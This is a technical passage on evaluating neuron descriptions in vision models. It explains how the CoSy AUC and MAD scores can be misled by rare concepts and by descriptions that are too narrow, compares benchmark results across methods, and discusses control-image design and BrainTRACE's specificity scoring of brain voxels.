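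MAD rose more, especially for ViT-B/16, and a smaller spread among the controls can explain most of the rise. If photographs of a class activate its unit about as strongly as generated pictures do, they lie about 13 standard deviations above the mean and contribute about 0.001 × 13², or 17 percent, of the controls' variance. Removing them shrinks the standard deviation by about 9 percent, which should raise MAD from 13.1 to about 14.4, close to the observed 14.7.

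ViT-B/16 has twice the MAD of ResNet18, although their AUCs are nearly equal and every label is correct by construction. A higher MAD is therefore not evidence that one model's descriptions are better than another's.

Telling a true label from a random one is easy because the two usually have almost nothing in common. For the output unit of ImageNet's "Windsor tie" class, a random label is much more likely to be something like "submarine" than "suit", and even a crude score would separate pictures of submarines from pictures of ties. In practice, most doubtful descriptions are near misses, such as "man in a suit" for a unit that tracks neckties.

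A concept that often appears alongside what a unit tracks can score almost as well as the correct concept. Suppose a unit tracks ties, and 40 of 50 generated images of men in suits include one. Each of those 40 activates the unit more strongly than 99 percent of the control photographs do. The other ten show open collars and rank like random photographs. The AUC for "men in suits" is then 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 0.89.

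The opposite error, labeling a unit that tracks suits "necktie", can score even higher. Suppose every generated necktie comes with a suit, and 250 of 10,000 control photographs show a man in a suit with an open collar. If the unit responds to these 250 as it does to the generated pictures, the concept images activate it more in only half of those comparisons. If they activate it more in all the others, the AUC is still 0.9875. The unit's complete failure to distinguish suits without ties from ties lowers the AUC by only 0.0125, half the 2.5 percent share of the controls that show such suits.

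### The benchmark of description methods

Kopf and colleagues used CoSy to compare the captioning method MILAN, the word-matching method CLIP-Dissect, and INVERT, a method by Bykov and colleagues. INVERT chooses the label from a photograph collection, or a combination of labels such as "dog OR llama", for which the unit's activations best separate photographs with the label from those without it. The benchmark limited INVERT to single labels.

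The benchmark covered 50 random units near the end of each of six models. Each cell gives the average AUC followed by the average MAD.

| Model and training data | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.61 / 0.69 | 0.93 / 3.85 | 0.93 / 3.23 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.44 / −0.08 | 0.95 / 4.98 | 0.96 / 4.62 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 / 0.12 | 0.78 / 1.29 | 0.89 / 1.67 |
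| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 / 0.37 | 0.95 / 4.59 | 0.73 / 2.70 |
| DenseNet161, Places365 | 0.56 / 0.44 | 0.82 / 2.52 | 0.85 / 2.21 |
| ResNet50, Places365 | 0.65 / 1.11 | 0.92 / 3.73 | 0.94 / 3.54 |

MILAN came last throughout, often near chance. Kopf and colleagues attribute much of this to descriptions such as "white areas", "nothing" and "similar patterns", which an image generator can't draw reliably. A low score for "white areas" is therefore weak evidence about the unit, because the generated pictures may not show white areas. Kopf and colleagues reply that people should be able to understand a description. That is a fair criticism of "nothing", but less so of "white areas", which is easy to understand and could be correct.

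The order of the other two methods, INVERT and CLIP-Dissect, depends on the score. INVERT had the higher AUC in four models, but it chooses its labels by AUC. CLIP-Dissect had the higher MAD in five. Some gaps are also too small to matter. On ResNet50 with ImageNet, the average AUCs were 0.95 and 0.96, but individual units varied by 0.06 to 0.08, so with 50 units each average is uncertain by about 0.01.

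Scores from different studies are also hard to compare. When Zaigrajew and colleagues scored 100 units from the same layer of the same ResNet50, CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.87 and INVERT 0.88. On the Places365 version of the model, CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.89 and INVERT 0.84. The differences between the studies are larger than sampling different units would usually produce, so some detail of the setup probably differed. A comparison of methods is safest when one team scores them all on the same units with the same pictures and controls.

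### What a high score establishes

An AUC of 0.98 for "necktie" means that the images generated for that word activate the unit more than nearly all ordinary photographs do. This is good evidence that neckties, as this generator renders them, are sufficient to activate the unit. It rules out a description unrelated to the unit. It also rules out a unit that responds equally to everything, which a high mean activation alone would not rule out.

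A high AUC doesn't mean that the generated pictures activate the unit as strongly as the photographs that activate it most. In the tests by Bouanani and colleagues, labels from different methods had average AUCs between 0.81 and 0.90 over four groups of units. In one group, from ResNet-50, the generated pictures averaged only 28 to 41 percent of the unit's highest activation on photographs. Something else in those top photographs activated the units much more than the labelled concept did.

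Bouanani and colleagues interpret an AUC near 1 as strong specificity. Their controls are 500 random photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, so the score shows that the unit responds less to most everyday scenes than to concept images. The claim that the unit also responds weakly to distractors is stronger, and the score may not support it, because 500 random photographs may contain very few distractors such as men in suits without ties.

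Despite these limits, the design has practical advantages. It can test any wording without labelled photographs, and it works for any type of vision model because it needs only the unit's activations. It also gives every method the same test. Before CoSy, developers mostly judged their own methods in their own ways. For example, MILAN's developers compared its phrases with human-written ones, while CLIP-Dissect's and INVERT's developers checked labels for output units against class names. The test also takes little computing time. Kopf and colleagues generated 50 pictures for each of three descriptions in about 12 minutes on three graphics processors.

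The test requires a generator that can draw the concept. Bouanani and colleagues had no suitable generator when they labelled units of a model for detecting skin cancer, so they used real images instead. They measured the correlation between a unit's activations and a second model's estimate of how well the label fitted each image.

CoSy's scores, AUC and MAD, are still in regular use. Zaigrajew and colleagues used both in 2026 to compare their method with older ones, on models that include the recent image encoder DINOv3. In the same year, Ferrando and colleagues used AUC to score their descriptions of SAE features, and their main methods scored between 0.66 and 0.84. *VITAL* (2025) applies both scores to synthetic images that visualise what a unit responds to most strongly, with the unit's 50 most activating photographs as the controls. But Oikarinen and colleagues advise against relying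 on either score alone, because both failed one of their two basic checks on evaluation measures.

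## How both scores mislead on rare concepts and overly narrow descriptions

Suppose that 100 photographs in a collection of 100,000 show a necktie and the other 99,900 serve as controls. A unit whose activation is always 1 or 0 is active on 90 of the necktie photographs and 999 of the controls, or 1 percent. A random necktie photograph has a higher activation than a random control with a probability of 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891. The two activations are equal with a probability of 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.99 = 0.108, and half credit for these pairs adds 0.054. AUC is therefore 0.945. MAD, divided by the controls' standard deviation, is 0.89/0.0995, or 8.9.

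Both scores look excellent, but only 90 of the 1,089 photographs that activate the unit contain a necktie. Anyone who trusts the label "necktie" and infers a necktie whenever the unit is active will be wrong about eleven times out of twelve.

This happens because neckties are rare. In the table below, the unit always responds to 90 percent of necktie photographs and 1 percent of the others, and only the number of necktie photographs changes.

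| Photographs with a necktie, out of 100,000 | AUC | MAD | Share of active photographs with a necktie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.945 | 8.9 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.945 | 8.9 | 48% |
| 100 | 0.945 | 8.9 | 8.3% |
| 10 | 0.945 | 8.9 | 0.9% |

AUC and MAD compare two groups of images, and neither score depends on the groups' relative sizes. In a test with generated images, the tester chooses the number of concept images, usually 50, so the scores don't reflect how common the concept is in ordinary photographs.

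### Deleting and adding labels

"Necktie" is too narrow a description of this unit because it leaves out most of what activates it. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues developed two tests of which scores detect descriptions that are too narrow or too broad. Both tests start with a unit, a correct concept for it, and labels for whether each image contains the concept.

1. In the missing labels test, they delete each positive label with a probability of one half. The remaining labels describe a concept that is too narrow, much as "black cat" would be for a unit that responds to all cats.
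2. In the extra labels test, they add positive labels to random images until the expected number has doubled. The new labels describe a concept that is too broad.

They then recalculate the score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The altered labels describe the unit less well, so the score should fall, and they count only falls of more than 0.001. A score passes if it falls by that much for more than 90 percent of units in both tests.

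In their "pets" example, a unit responds to the two dogs and the cat among six animal pictures. To see how rarity affects the result, suppose we add 9,994 landscapes without animals, none of which activates the unit. The table compares AUC with intersection over union (IoU), the number of images that both contain the concept and activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one.

| Description | AUC, six images | AUC, 10,000 images | IoU, either set |
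|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.875 | 0.99995 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.80 | 0.9999 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | undefined, no controls | 0.75 | 0.50 |

With six images, AUC clearly separates "pet" from "cat". With 10,000 images, the two dogs that "cat" leaves out are only two of 9,999 controls, and the difference almost disappears. IoU ignores images that neither contain the concept nor activate the unit, so the landscapes do not affect it. AUC still shows that "animal" is too broad, because half of the animal pictures do not activate the unit.

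The same reasoning gives a general formula. Suppose a unit is active on exactly those images that contain its concept, which make up a share $p$ of the collection. After half of the labels are gone, a share $p/2$ of the collection consists of active images that now count as controls. Concept images only equal these controls and outrank all the others, so AUC falls from 1 by

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{p/2}{1-p/2}=\frac{p}{2(2-p)},$$

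which is about $p/4$ when $p$ is small. Oikarinen and colleagues simulated such ideal units and obtained the same values. The table also shows F1, which combines P(active | concept) and P(concept | active) into one number. It is their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either number is low.

| Share of images with the concept | Fall in AUC | Fall in MAD | Fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49.9% | 0.166 | 0.221 | 0.333 |
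| 10% | 0.026 | 0.035 | 0.333 |
| 1% | 0.0025 | 0.0033 | 0.334 |
| 0.1% | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.334 |
| 0.01% | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.335 |

Each ImageNet class makes up 0.1 percent of the validation set, so for a concept as common as one class, losing half of its labels changes AUC by less than 0.001.

### Which scores pass

Oikarinen and colleagues applied both tests to 18 measures on eight sets of real units from vision and language models. Five measures passed. Besides F1 and IoU, these were correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC. Correlation is the familiar Pearson coefficient,

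$$\rho=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(a_i-\mu_a)(c_i-\mu_c)}{\sigma_a\sigma_c},$$

where $a_i$ is the unit's activation on image $i$, $c_i$ is the label, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are means and standard deviations over all $n$ images. Cosine similarity is the same calculation without subtracting the means. AUPRC is the area under a curve that plots P(active | concept) against P(concept | active) as the threshold for counting the concept as present changes.

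The table gives the percentage of real units for which each score fell, averaged over the eight sets. "AUC" here is the CoSy version, and MAD is the difference between the means without division.

| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, as in CoSy | 52.8 | 99.99 | fails |
| MAD | 59.8 | 99.3 | fails |
| Correlation | 99.4 | 99.9 | passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5 | 99.3 | passes |
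| AUPRC | 95.6 | 99.5 | passes |
| F1 | 93.7 | 99.8 | passes |
| IoU | 93.6 | 99.8 | passes |

For both AUC and MAD, the averages hide a large difference between sets. Two of the eight sets came from models that detect traits of birds, such as wing colour, and each trait appears in at least 5 percent of the images. On these sets, removing half of the correct labels lowered AUC for every unit and MAD for more than 95 percent of units. On the other six sets, where concepts are mostly rarer, it lowered AUC for only 21 to 50 percent of units and MAD for 45 to 50 percent, so neither score is useful there for detecting that labels are missing.

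The result depends little on using 0.001 as the smallest fall that counts. For the output units of one ImageNet classifier, AUC fell by more than 0.0001 in 78 percent of cases but by more than 0.01 in only 4 percent. Correlation fell by more than 0.01 in 99.9 percent of cases.

Real descriptions may not be wrong at random. Someone who calls a cat unit "black cat" leaves out cats of other colors rather than a random half of all cats. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with real categories from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific. When they replaced each broad concept with its largest subcategory, AUC fell for 54 percent of units and MAD for 52 percent, compared with 100 percent for correlation and 92 percent for F1. When they replaced narrow concepts with the next broader category, AUC fell for 96 percent of units and MAD for all of them. Random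 deletion therefore seems to be a fair model of an overly narrow description.

A measure can pass both tests and still have other flaws. Cosine similarity, for example, depends on a unit's average activation. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of the units in one model, cosine similarity could barely match units with their correct concepts, while the other measures were unaffected. This is a reason to prefer correlation, since a constant shift in activation carries no information about what a unit tracks.

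### Units whose function is known

The label tests show whether a score reacts to an error, but not whether it picks out the correct description among many. To test that, Oikarinen and colleagues used units with known functions, mostly output units. Pairing 1,000 output units with 1,000 class names gives a million pairs, of which 1,000 are correct. They ranked all the pairs by score and summarized the ranking with a number that is 1 if every correct pair ranks above every incorrect one and close to 0 if the order is random.

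They did this in ten setups. The table shows the average result, then the results for two setups that use the same ImageNet classifier. The first has only the 1,000 classes, and the second adds 400 units and labels for broader categories.

| Score | Average of ten setups | 1,000 classes | With 400 broader categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
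| AUPRC | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| AUC, as in CoSy | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| MAD | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.19 |

MAD is nearly perfect when the wrong labels are simply other classes, but it fails almost completely once broader categories are present. This is probably because ImageNet has many dog breeds and a unit for all dogs responds strongly to every one, so "poodle" and "beagle" get about the same MAD as "dog". The check by Kopf and colleagues, in which true labels scored far above random ones, resembled the first, easier setup.

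MAD's average is low partly because of these setups with broader categories. Its average rank among the measures was somewhat better than AUC's. Oikarinen and colleagues also caution that hidden units may differ from output units, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the label tests, whose results follow from arithmetic.

### "Black cat" and "cat"

With generated images, an overly narrow description can score as well as the correct one. The control photographs are the same for every description, so both scores depend only on how strongly the generated pictures activate the unit. If a unit responds equally to all cats, "black cat" and "cat" get the same AUC and MAD, apart from chance differences between pictures.

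Similarly, the description "striped silk necktie" scores as well as "necktie" for a unit that responds to all neckties. If a unit responds equally to neckties and cupcakes, "necktie" scores as well as "necktie or cupcake".

A narrow description can score higher than the correct one. Some pictures generated for "necktie" may show a small tie on a distant figure, which gives a low activation after average pooling. Pictures generated for "Windsor knot" are more likely to be close-ups. A method that chooses the description with the highest score would then choose "Windsor knot" for a unit that responds to every necktie.

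Real units show similar patterns. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew and colleagues list the descriptions that several methods gave to the same units. For one unit in a ResNet18, "great grey owl" and "bird of prey" both had an AUC of 0.99. For a unit in a ResNet50, three methods returned "terrapin", "turtle" and "python", which all scored 0.99. The unit might respond to reptiles in general, to turtles and snakes separately, or to a texture that their skins share. These AUC scores can't distinguish between those hypotheses, or between "turtle" and "terrapin".

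### Why testers who generate images use these scores

Testers can't simply replace AUC with F1 or correlation, because these measures require a correct label for every image, and a generated test provides labels only for the generated pictures. The pictures made for "necktie" are supposed to show neckties, but the tester counts all the controls as images without neckties, although nobody has checked them.

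Suppose 500 of 50,000 control photographs contain a necktie, and a unit is active on exactly those images, generated or photographed, that contain one. "Necktie" is then a perfect description. But the test counts only the 50 generated images as neckties, out of 550 active images, so F1 is 0.17 and correlation is 0.30, while AUC is 0.995. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore consider AUC's low sensitivity to missing labels desirable for this kind of data. Kopf and colleagues benefited from the same property when they left the correct class among the controls and AUC barely changed.

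Suppose instead that the unit tracks men in suits. All 50 generated images of neckties also show a suit and activate the unit, and the 500 controls that activate it show men in suits with open collars. "Necktie" is then a poor description, but the activations and labels could be the same as before, and so could AUC, MAD, F1 and correlation. No formula based on the activations and labels can distinguish the two cases, so someone has to check what the 500 photographs show.

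### Adding a measure on natural photographs

Oikarinen and colleagues suggest several remedies. The one they consider perhaps the best is to use generated pictures only for what they measure well, the share of concept images that activate the unit, and to combine this with P(concept | active) measured on existing images. Huang and colleagues did this for language models, with a second model supplying the labels for existing text. For the unit at the start of this section, the two numbers are 0.90 and 0.083, so F1 is

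$$F_1=\frac{2\times0.90\times0.083}{0.90+0.083}\approx0.15.$$

This reveals the problem that an AUC of 0.945 conceals. It is also cheap, because only the photographs that activate the unit need labels.

Another option is to have a separate model estimate whether each image, including the controls, contains the concept, instead of using the prompt as the label. Any of the five passing measures can then be used, but errors in the model's labels affect the score.

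Oikarinen and colleagues also tried combining scores with opposite weaknesses. Their ordinary AUC, which treats the description as the predictor, detects descriptions that are too narrow but often misses those that are too broad. In the missing labels test, the harmonic mean of this AUC and the CoSy version fell for 96 percent of units in one model and 89 percent in another. In the extra labels test, it fell for more than 99 percent of units in both. The researchers consider these combinations promising but say they need further study. The ordinary AUC also requires labels for the controls, so they still need checking.

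People can supply the labels, but their mistakes are a bigger problem when the concept is rare. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues found that paid online raters gave the wrong answer about 13 percent of the time. If 100 of 100,000 photographs contain a necktie, raters with this error rate would correctly mark 87 of them and wrongly mark about 13,000 others. A correlation calculated from these labels would be almost meaningless.

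They show raters mainly the photographs that matter most to the correlation, those with a high activation and a high probability of containing the concept. SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, provides a rough estimate of that probability. They then weight each answer to correct for the unequal chance of selecting its photograph. This correction is essential because even correlation fails the extra labels test under a common shortcut that takes half of the images from the top activations and half at random, without weighting.

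Second, they combine several raters' answers by Bayes' rule instead of a majority vote. If three raters independently say "yes", the probability that a photograph contains the concept rises to 75 percent when 1 in 100 photographs contains it, but only to 23 percent when 1 in 1,000 does. A majority vote would treat both cases as certain.

Choosing the photographs this way reduced the number of labels needed about thirtyfold, and combining the answers reduced it about another fivefold. Labelling the whole collection for one description would have cost about $600. When Oikarinen and colleagues compared description methods by this measure, the best one overall described a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". This fits the label tests, since such a description can name several triggers and each of them raises its score on natural photographs.

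### A recent benchmark with both kinds of score

Zaigrajew and colleagues scored their own method (LINE) and three older ones with AUC and MAD. Because neither score passes both label tests, they added a third measure based on natural photographs. They used SigLIP to estimate how well each description fitted every photograph in a validation set, then correlated these estimates with the unit's activations.

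One of the older methods is Describe-and-Dissect (DnD), the captioning method from *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*. The table shows averages across 100 units from each of six models. The last two columns cover only the four ResNets, because a bug in DnD's code affected its results on the two vision transformers.

| Method | AUC, six models | Correlation, six models | AUC, four ResNets | Correlation, four ResNets |
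|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.047 | 0.95 | 0.056 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.024 | 0.89 | 0.032 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 0.024 | 0.84 | 0.033 |
| DnD | 0.76 | 0.041 | 0.83 | 0.058 |

LINE's descriptions are less accurate than its AUC of 0.95 suggests and more accurate than its correlation of 0.047 suggests. Suppose that 1 photograph in 1,000 contains the concept and that the average activation for these photographs is 3.71 standard deviations above that for the rest, which is LINE's average MAD. Even with perfect labels, the correlation would be only about 3.71 × √0.001, or 0.12, because most of the variation in activation occurs among photographs without the concept. A correlation of 0.047 is low even compared with 0.12, but much of its distance from 1 is due to the concept's rarity rather than to bad descriptions.

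DnD ranks last of the four methods on AUC but second on correlation. The bug doesn't explain this. On the four ResNets alone, DnD is still last on AUC, though only just, and its correlation is slightly higher than LINE's. On the two ResNets trained on Places365, it has the highest correlation. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute DnD's low AUC to overly broad descriptions, such as "various perched creatures", and acknowledge that CoSy may favour more specific concepts. Both points agree with the label tests, in which AUC fell when a description became too broad but barely changed when it became too narrow.

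Two further comparisons in the same benchmark support this reading. LINE's search for new descriptions raised the average AUC on all six models, but on three of them the best label from the starting vocabulary had a higher correlation than the new description. When Zaigrajew and colleagues joined LINE's three best concepts for each unit into one description, the average AUC rose only from 0.95 to 0.96, while the correlation rose from 0.047 to 0.072. On DINOv3, AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.92, while the correlation rose from 0.032 to 0.047. The single labels had probably left out some of what activates these units, though AUC hardly reflected this.

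These correlations rely on SigLIP's labels for what each photograph shows, which is a weakness. When Oikarinen and colleagues replaced true labels with SigLIP's in their matching task, correlation's result fell only from 1.00 to 0.97 for the 1,000 classes, but from 0.94 to 0.70 once broader categories were included. SigLIP's labels are therefore least reliable for comparing narrow descriptions with broad ones, the comparison that matters here. Labelling errors could easily account for the small gap between LINE and DnD on the ResNets. They are less likely to explain why DnD has a much higher correlation than CLIP-Dissect and INVERT on the ResNets despite a lower AUC.

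## Choosing control images, distractors and negative prompts

Control images can rule out the possibility that a unit tracks some other feature only if they contain that feature. For example, a unit that tracks suits can pass a test for "necktie" against 50,000 random photographs, because few of them show a suit without a tie. Fifty pictures of men in suits with open collars would reveal the mistake. If the unit responds to them as strongly as to the generated neckties, its AUC against them is 0.5.

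### Six kinds of control image

For "necktie", the table runs roughly from the controls that a wrong description passes most easily to those it is most likely to fail.

| Control images | Example | Rival excluded if the unit stays quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Random photographs | A beach, a bus, a plate of food | The unit responds to almost anything |
| Generated images of random concepts | The same subjects, drawn by the generator that drew the neckties | The look of generated pictures |
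| The wider category | A glove, a boot, a raincoat | Clothing in general |
| Sibling concepts | A scarf, a lanyard | Anything worn around the neck |
| Companions without the concept | A man in a suit with an open collar | Suits, shirt collars, men's faces |
| Images matched in colour and texture | A cushion in the same striped silk | Stripes, sheen or colour |

Random photographs exclude little, but they show how the unit behaves on ordinary images, which none of the other sets does.

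Generated controls should use the same prompt wording as the concept images, except for the concept itself. If the necktie prompt asks for a close-up, the controls should be close-ups too, so that average pooling affects both sets equally. Kopf and colleagues ran a similar control when they scored output units with random labels. They got an AUC of about 0.5, which suggests that the look of generated images does little to activate output units on average, though a hidden unit could still respond to it.

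If gloves and boots activate the unit, "necktie" is probably too narrow a description, and "clothing" is the next one to try. Sibling concepts, such as scarves and lanyards, can reveal more because each shares different features with a necktie. A scarf is cloth around the neck but usually has no collar behind it, while a lanyard hangs down the chest but has no knot. If the unit responds to lanyards and not to scarves, the hanging strip probably matters more than the cloth.

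When a unit's description comes from its top-activating images, the most important things to control for are those that often appear with the concept, since the top images usually show both. They are also difficult to separate from the concept in generated images, because a model prompted for a man in a suit will often add a tie.

The order in the table depends on the rival explanation. A unit that tracks stripes would easily pass the open-collar test if the shirts were plain, but it would fail on the silk cushion. A tester who can make only two or three sets should choose them to test the rival explanations that seem most likely for this unit.

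Each set needs its own score. If a tester pools several sets, the AUC is the average of the separate AUCs, weighted by the number of images in each set:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{pooled}}=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}\,\text{AUC}_k.$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of images in set $k$ and $n$ is the total. Suppose the suit unit has an AUC of 0.99 against 500 random photographs and 0.50 against 50 open collars. The pooled AUC is (500 × 0.99 + 50 × 0.50)/550, or about 0.95, which hides the unit's failure to separate suits from open collars. The separate sets can be small. With 50 concept images and 50 controls, a unit that responds equally to both will have an AUC between about 0.39 and 0.61 in 95 percent of tests.

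### Controls that already activate the unit strongly

An AUC of 0.56 is a good result for *VITAL* because the controls are the 50 ImageNet photographs that activate each neuron most. It would be a poor result if the controls were chosen at random.

VITAL produces feature visualisations rather than testing descriptions. These are synthetic images that show what a neuron responds to, made by matching an image's internal activations to those of the photographs that activate the neuron most. VITAL aims for an AUC near 0.5, which means that the synthetic images activate the neuron about as much as those photographs do. In a test on 90 neurons of a ResNet50, its images had an average AUC of 0.56 and a MAD of 0.16. Two older methods, which mainly maximise the activation, had AUCs of 0.31 and 0.26 and negative MADs.

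Suppose a unit is labeled "necktie", and the tester compares generated images of neckties with the photographs that activate the unit most strongly, rather than with random photographs. If the label is right, those photographs also show neckties, so they aren't distractors, and a good result is an AUC of about 0.5. An AUC of 0.05 would suggest that the photographs contain something that activates the unit more than a generated necktie does. Bouanani and colleagues found signs of this in units whose labels scored well against random photographs. But even an AUC of 0.5 would not show whether suits alone activate the unit, because those photographs may all contain both suits and neckties.

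### How neuroscientists tested the face area

Neuroscientists had to choose controls for similar claims about the brain long before anyone could generate test images. In *The Fusiform Face Area*, Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997) used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. In 12 of 15 people, an area on the underside of the brain was significantly more active for faces than for assorted common objects.

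The first comparison showed a stronger response to faces but left many other explanations open. The area might respond to any part of the human body, to any set of similar things, or to whatever holds a person's attention. The researchers therefore used that comparison to locate the area, then tested the same area with other controls. Scrambled faces control for simple visual features because they have much the same light and dark patches as intact faces. Houses control for seeing many examples of one category, and hands control for seeing part of a person. A demanding matching task made people attend to the other images as closely as to the faces. The area still responded more to faces in each test.

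*Face-Specific Processing in the Human Fusiform Gyrus* (McCarthy, Puce and colleagues, 1997), a second study from the same year, shows how much the first control matters. Participants saw faces mixed in with either objects or meaningless images. Faces activated regions on both sides of the brain when shown among meaningless images, but only a small region on the right when shown among objects. Flowers also activated both sides among meaningless images, but activated nothing among objects, so the same kind of evidence would have supported a "flower area" if meaningless images had been the only control.

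### BrainTRACE's three sets of images

*From Activation to Specificity* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) describes BrainTRACE, a system that automates this kind of testing. BrainTRACE takes a concept and searches the human brain for voxels that respond specifically to it. A voxel is the smallest volume of tissue that an fMRI scan measures separately, and each person's data had about 40,000 of them. The recordings came from a dataset in which eight people each viewed about 10,000 photographs, and the results cover the four who completed every session.

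A model trained on the recordings predicted how each voxel would respond to each generated picture, since these people never saw the pictures themselves. Golbari and colleagues discarded voxels whose predicted responses had a correlation below 0.2 with real ones. They also rescaled each voxel so that its responses to the measured photographs had mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A voxel's mean response to concept images is therefore close to CoSy's MAD with ordinary photographs as controls.

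For each of 260 concepts, BrainTRACE makes three sets of images, partly for the search and partly for a later validation.

| Set | How BrainTRACE makes it | Images per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Concept images | A language model writes varied prompts, and the generator FLUX.2 draws one picture for each | 200 for the search, 100 for validation |
| Distractors ("semantic negatives") | The language model names 10 related concepts and writes 10 prompts for each, none of which may mention the target | 80 to 100 for the search, about as many for validation |
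| Edits ("counterfactual negatives") | The language model writes 10 instructions for removing or replacing the concept in a picture, and FLUX.2 carries them out | 400 to 500, from 50 search pictures and 20 validation pictures |

For "human hands", the related concepts might be the human body, human legs and robot hands. For "person surfing", they might be a man fishing, a beach and a wave. These distractors include the wider category, similar concepts, and things that often appear with the target concept. Edited images are a stricter test because they keep most of the picture. For "text", an edit keeps the sign and its background but replaces the writing with shapes or paint. For "necktie", an edit could replace the tie with a scarf or open the collar.

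Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model that answers questions about images, then checks each distractor and edit for the concept. It can answer only yes or no, and BrainTRACE drops any picture that gets a yes. The whole process produces about 1,000 images and takes about two hours per concept on one high-end graphics processor.

BrainTRACE also looks for real photographs that people viewed in the scanner, so that it can test measured responses instead of predicted ones. For each related concept, it selects the 100 photographs that fit best according to CLIP, favouring those that fit the target least. It keeps a photograph only if Qwen3-VL-8B detects the related concept in it and does not detect the target.

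### Scoring against the hardest negatives

An average over all the distractors would let many easy ones hide a few revealing failures. BrainTRACE therefore compares the concept images with the distractors and edits that activate the voxel most. Let $a_v(x)$ be the response of voxel $v$ to image $x$, and let $x_1,\dots,x_N$ be the concept images. The activation score is their mean response:

$$S_{\text{act}}(v)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_v(x_i).$$

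The distractor score subtracts the mean response to $H_v$, the ten distractors that activate the voxel most:

$$S_{\text{neg}}(v)=S_{\text{act}}(v)-\frac{1}{10}\sum_{x\in H_v}a_v(x).$$

The edit score compares each picture with its own edits, $E_i$, and uses only the edit with the highest response:

$$S_{\text{edit}}(v)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(a_v(x_i)-\max_{x\in E_i}a_v(x)\Big),$$

where the average covers only pictures that have edits. The specificity score is the mean of $S_{\text{neg}}$ and $S_{\text{edit}}$.

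The same formulas work for a network unit. Suppose three necktie pictures give activations of 2.2, 2.0 and 1.8, with a mean of 2.0. If the ten hardest distractors average 1.5, the distractor score is 0.5. If the hardest edits of the three pictures give 0.6, 1.9 and 0.5, the activations drop by 1.6, 0.1 and 1.3, for an edit score of 1.0. The specificity score is then 0.75. The edit that gave 1.9 is worth inspecting, because whatever replaced that tie activated the unit almost as much as the tie did.

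These scores are strict. If the responses to 90 distractors follow a bell curve, the top ten average about 1.7 standard deviations above the overall mean. If responses to the concept images vary as much as responses to the distractors and average 1.5 standard deviations higher, the distractor score is negative, even though AUC against the same distractors is 0.86. A negative score means that the concept images don't outscore the distractors that activate the unit most, but the unit may still respond to the concept much more than to most distractors.

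### What happened to findings based on activation

Golbari and colleagues applied these scores to the findings of MindSimulator, an earlier method that uses CLIP to choose photographs of a concept and selects the voxels with the highest predicted response to them. For one person's brain, they counted a concept as found if its selected region had a positive activation score, and as a false positive if the region's specificity score on new images was negative. By this standard, 73.4 percent of the 260 concepts were false positives.

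For example, MindSimulator's developers had presented a region for surfing, but its predicted response stayed high for related pictures without surfing. Golbari and colleagues conclude that the region probably responds to water, people or body pose.

Selecting voxels by specificity instead reduced false positives to 23 percent and raised supported findings from 26.6 to 38.7 percent. BrainTRACE reported no region for the remaining 38.3 percent of concepts. Of the concepts with a reported region, about 37 percent (23/61.7) still failed on new images.

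The next table compares 100-voxel regions for each method's 50 best concepts, averaged over four people. "Max Activation" selects voxels by their mean response to generated concept images. "MindSimulator+" adds a vision-language check that the chosen photographs show the concept. Rows labeled "generated" use predicted responses to generated pictures, and rows labeled "measured" use real responses to photographs.

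| Score | Max Activation | MindSimulator | MindSimulator+ | BrainTRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation, generated | 2.76 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.05 |
| Activation, measured | 0.70 | 1.02 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Distractor score, generated | 0.08 | −0.44 | −0.26 | 0.62 |
| Distractor score, measured | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Edit score | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.98 |

Max Activation has the highest activation score on generated pictures, but its distractor score on them is close to zero. A strong response to concept images therefore poorly indicated specificity. BrainTRACE has a somewhat lower activation score but scores much higher on all three tests of specificity.

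MindSimulator's average edit score is positive, so removing the concept lowered the predicted response on average, even when Golbari and colleagues compared each picture with its hardest edit. Many of MindSimulator's regions may therefore respond to both the concept and related things, which would make the description too narrow rather than unrelated. The scores are not enough to support Golbari and colleagues' interpretation that the false positives are regions driven by correlated cues rather than by the concept.

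The improvement on measured responses also depends heavily on measured data. BrainTRACE's full selection rule combines five scores, one of which uses measured distractors. When Golbari and colleagues selected voxels using generated distractors alone, the distractor score was 0.94 on new generated pictures but 0.09 on photographs with measured responses. A rule that combined generated distractors, edits, and distractors from a large photograph collection scored 0.37 on the measured photographs, slightly below MindSimulator+ at 0.41. Passing a test with generated distractors was therefore weak evidence of specificity on photographs with measured responses.

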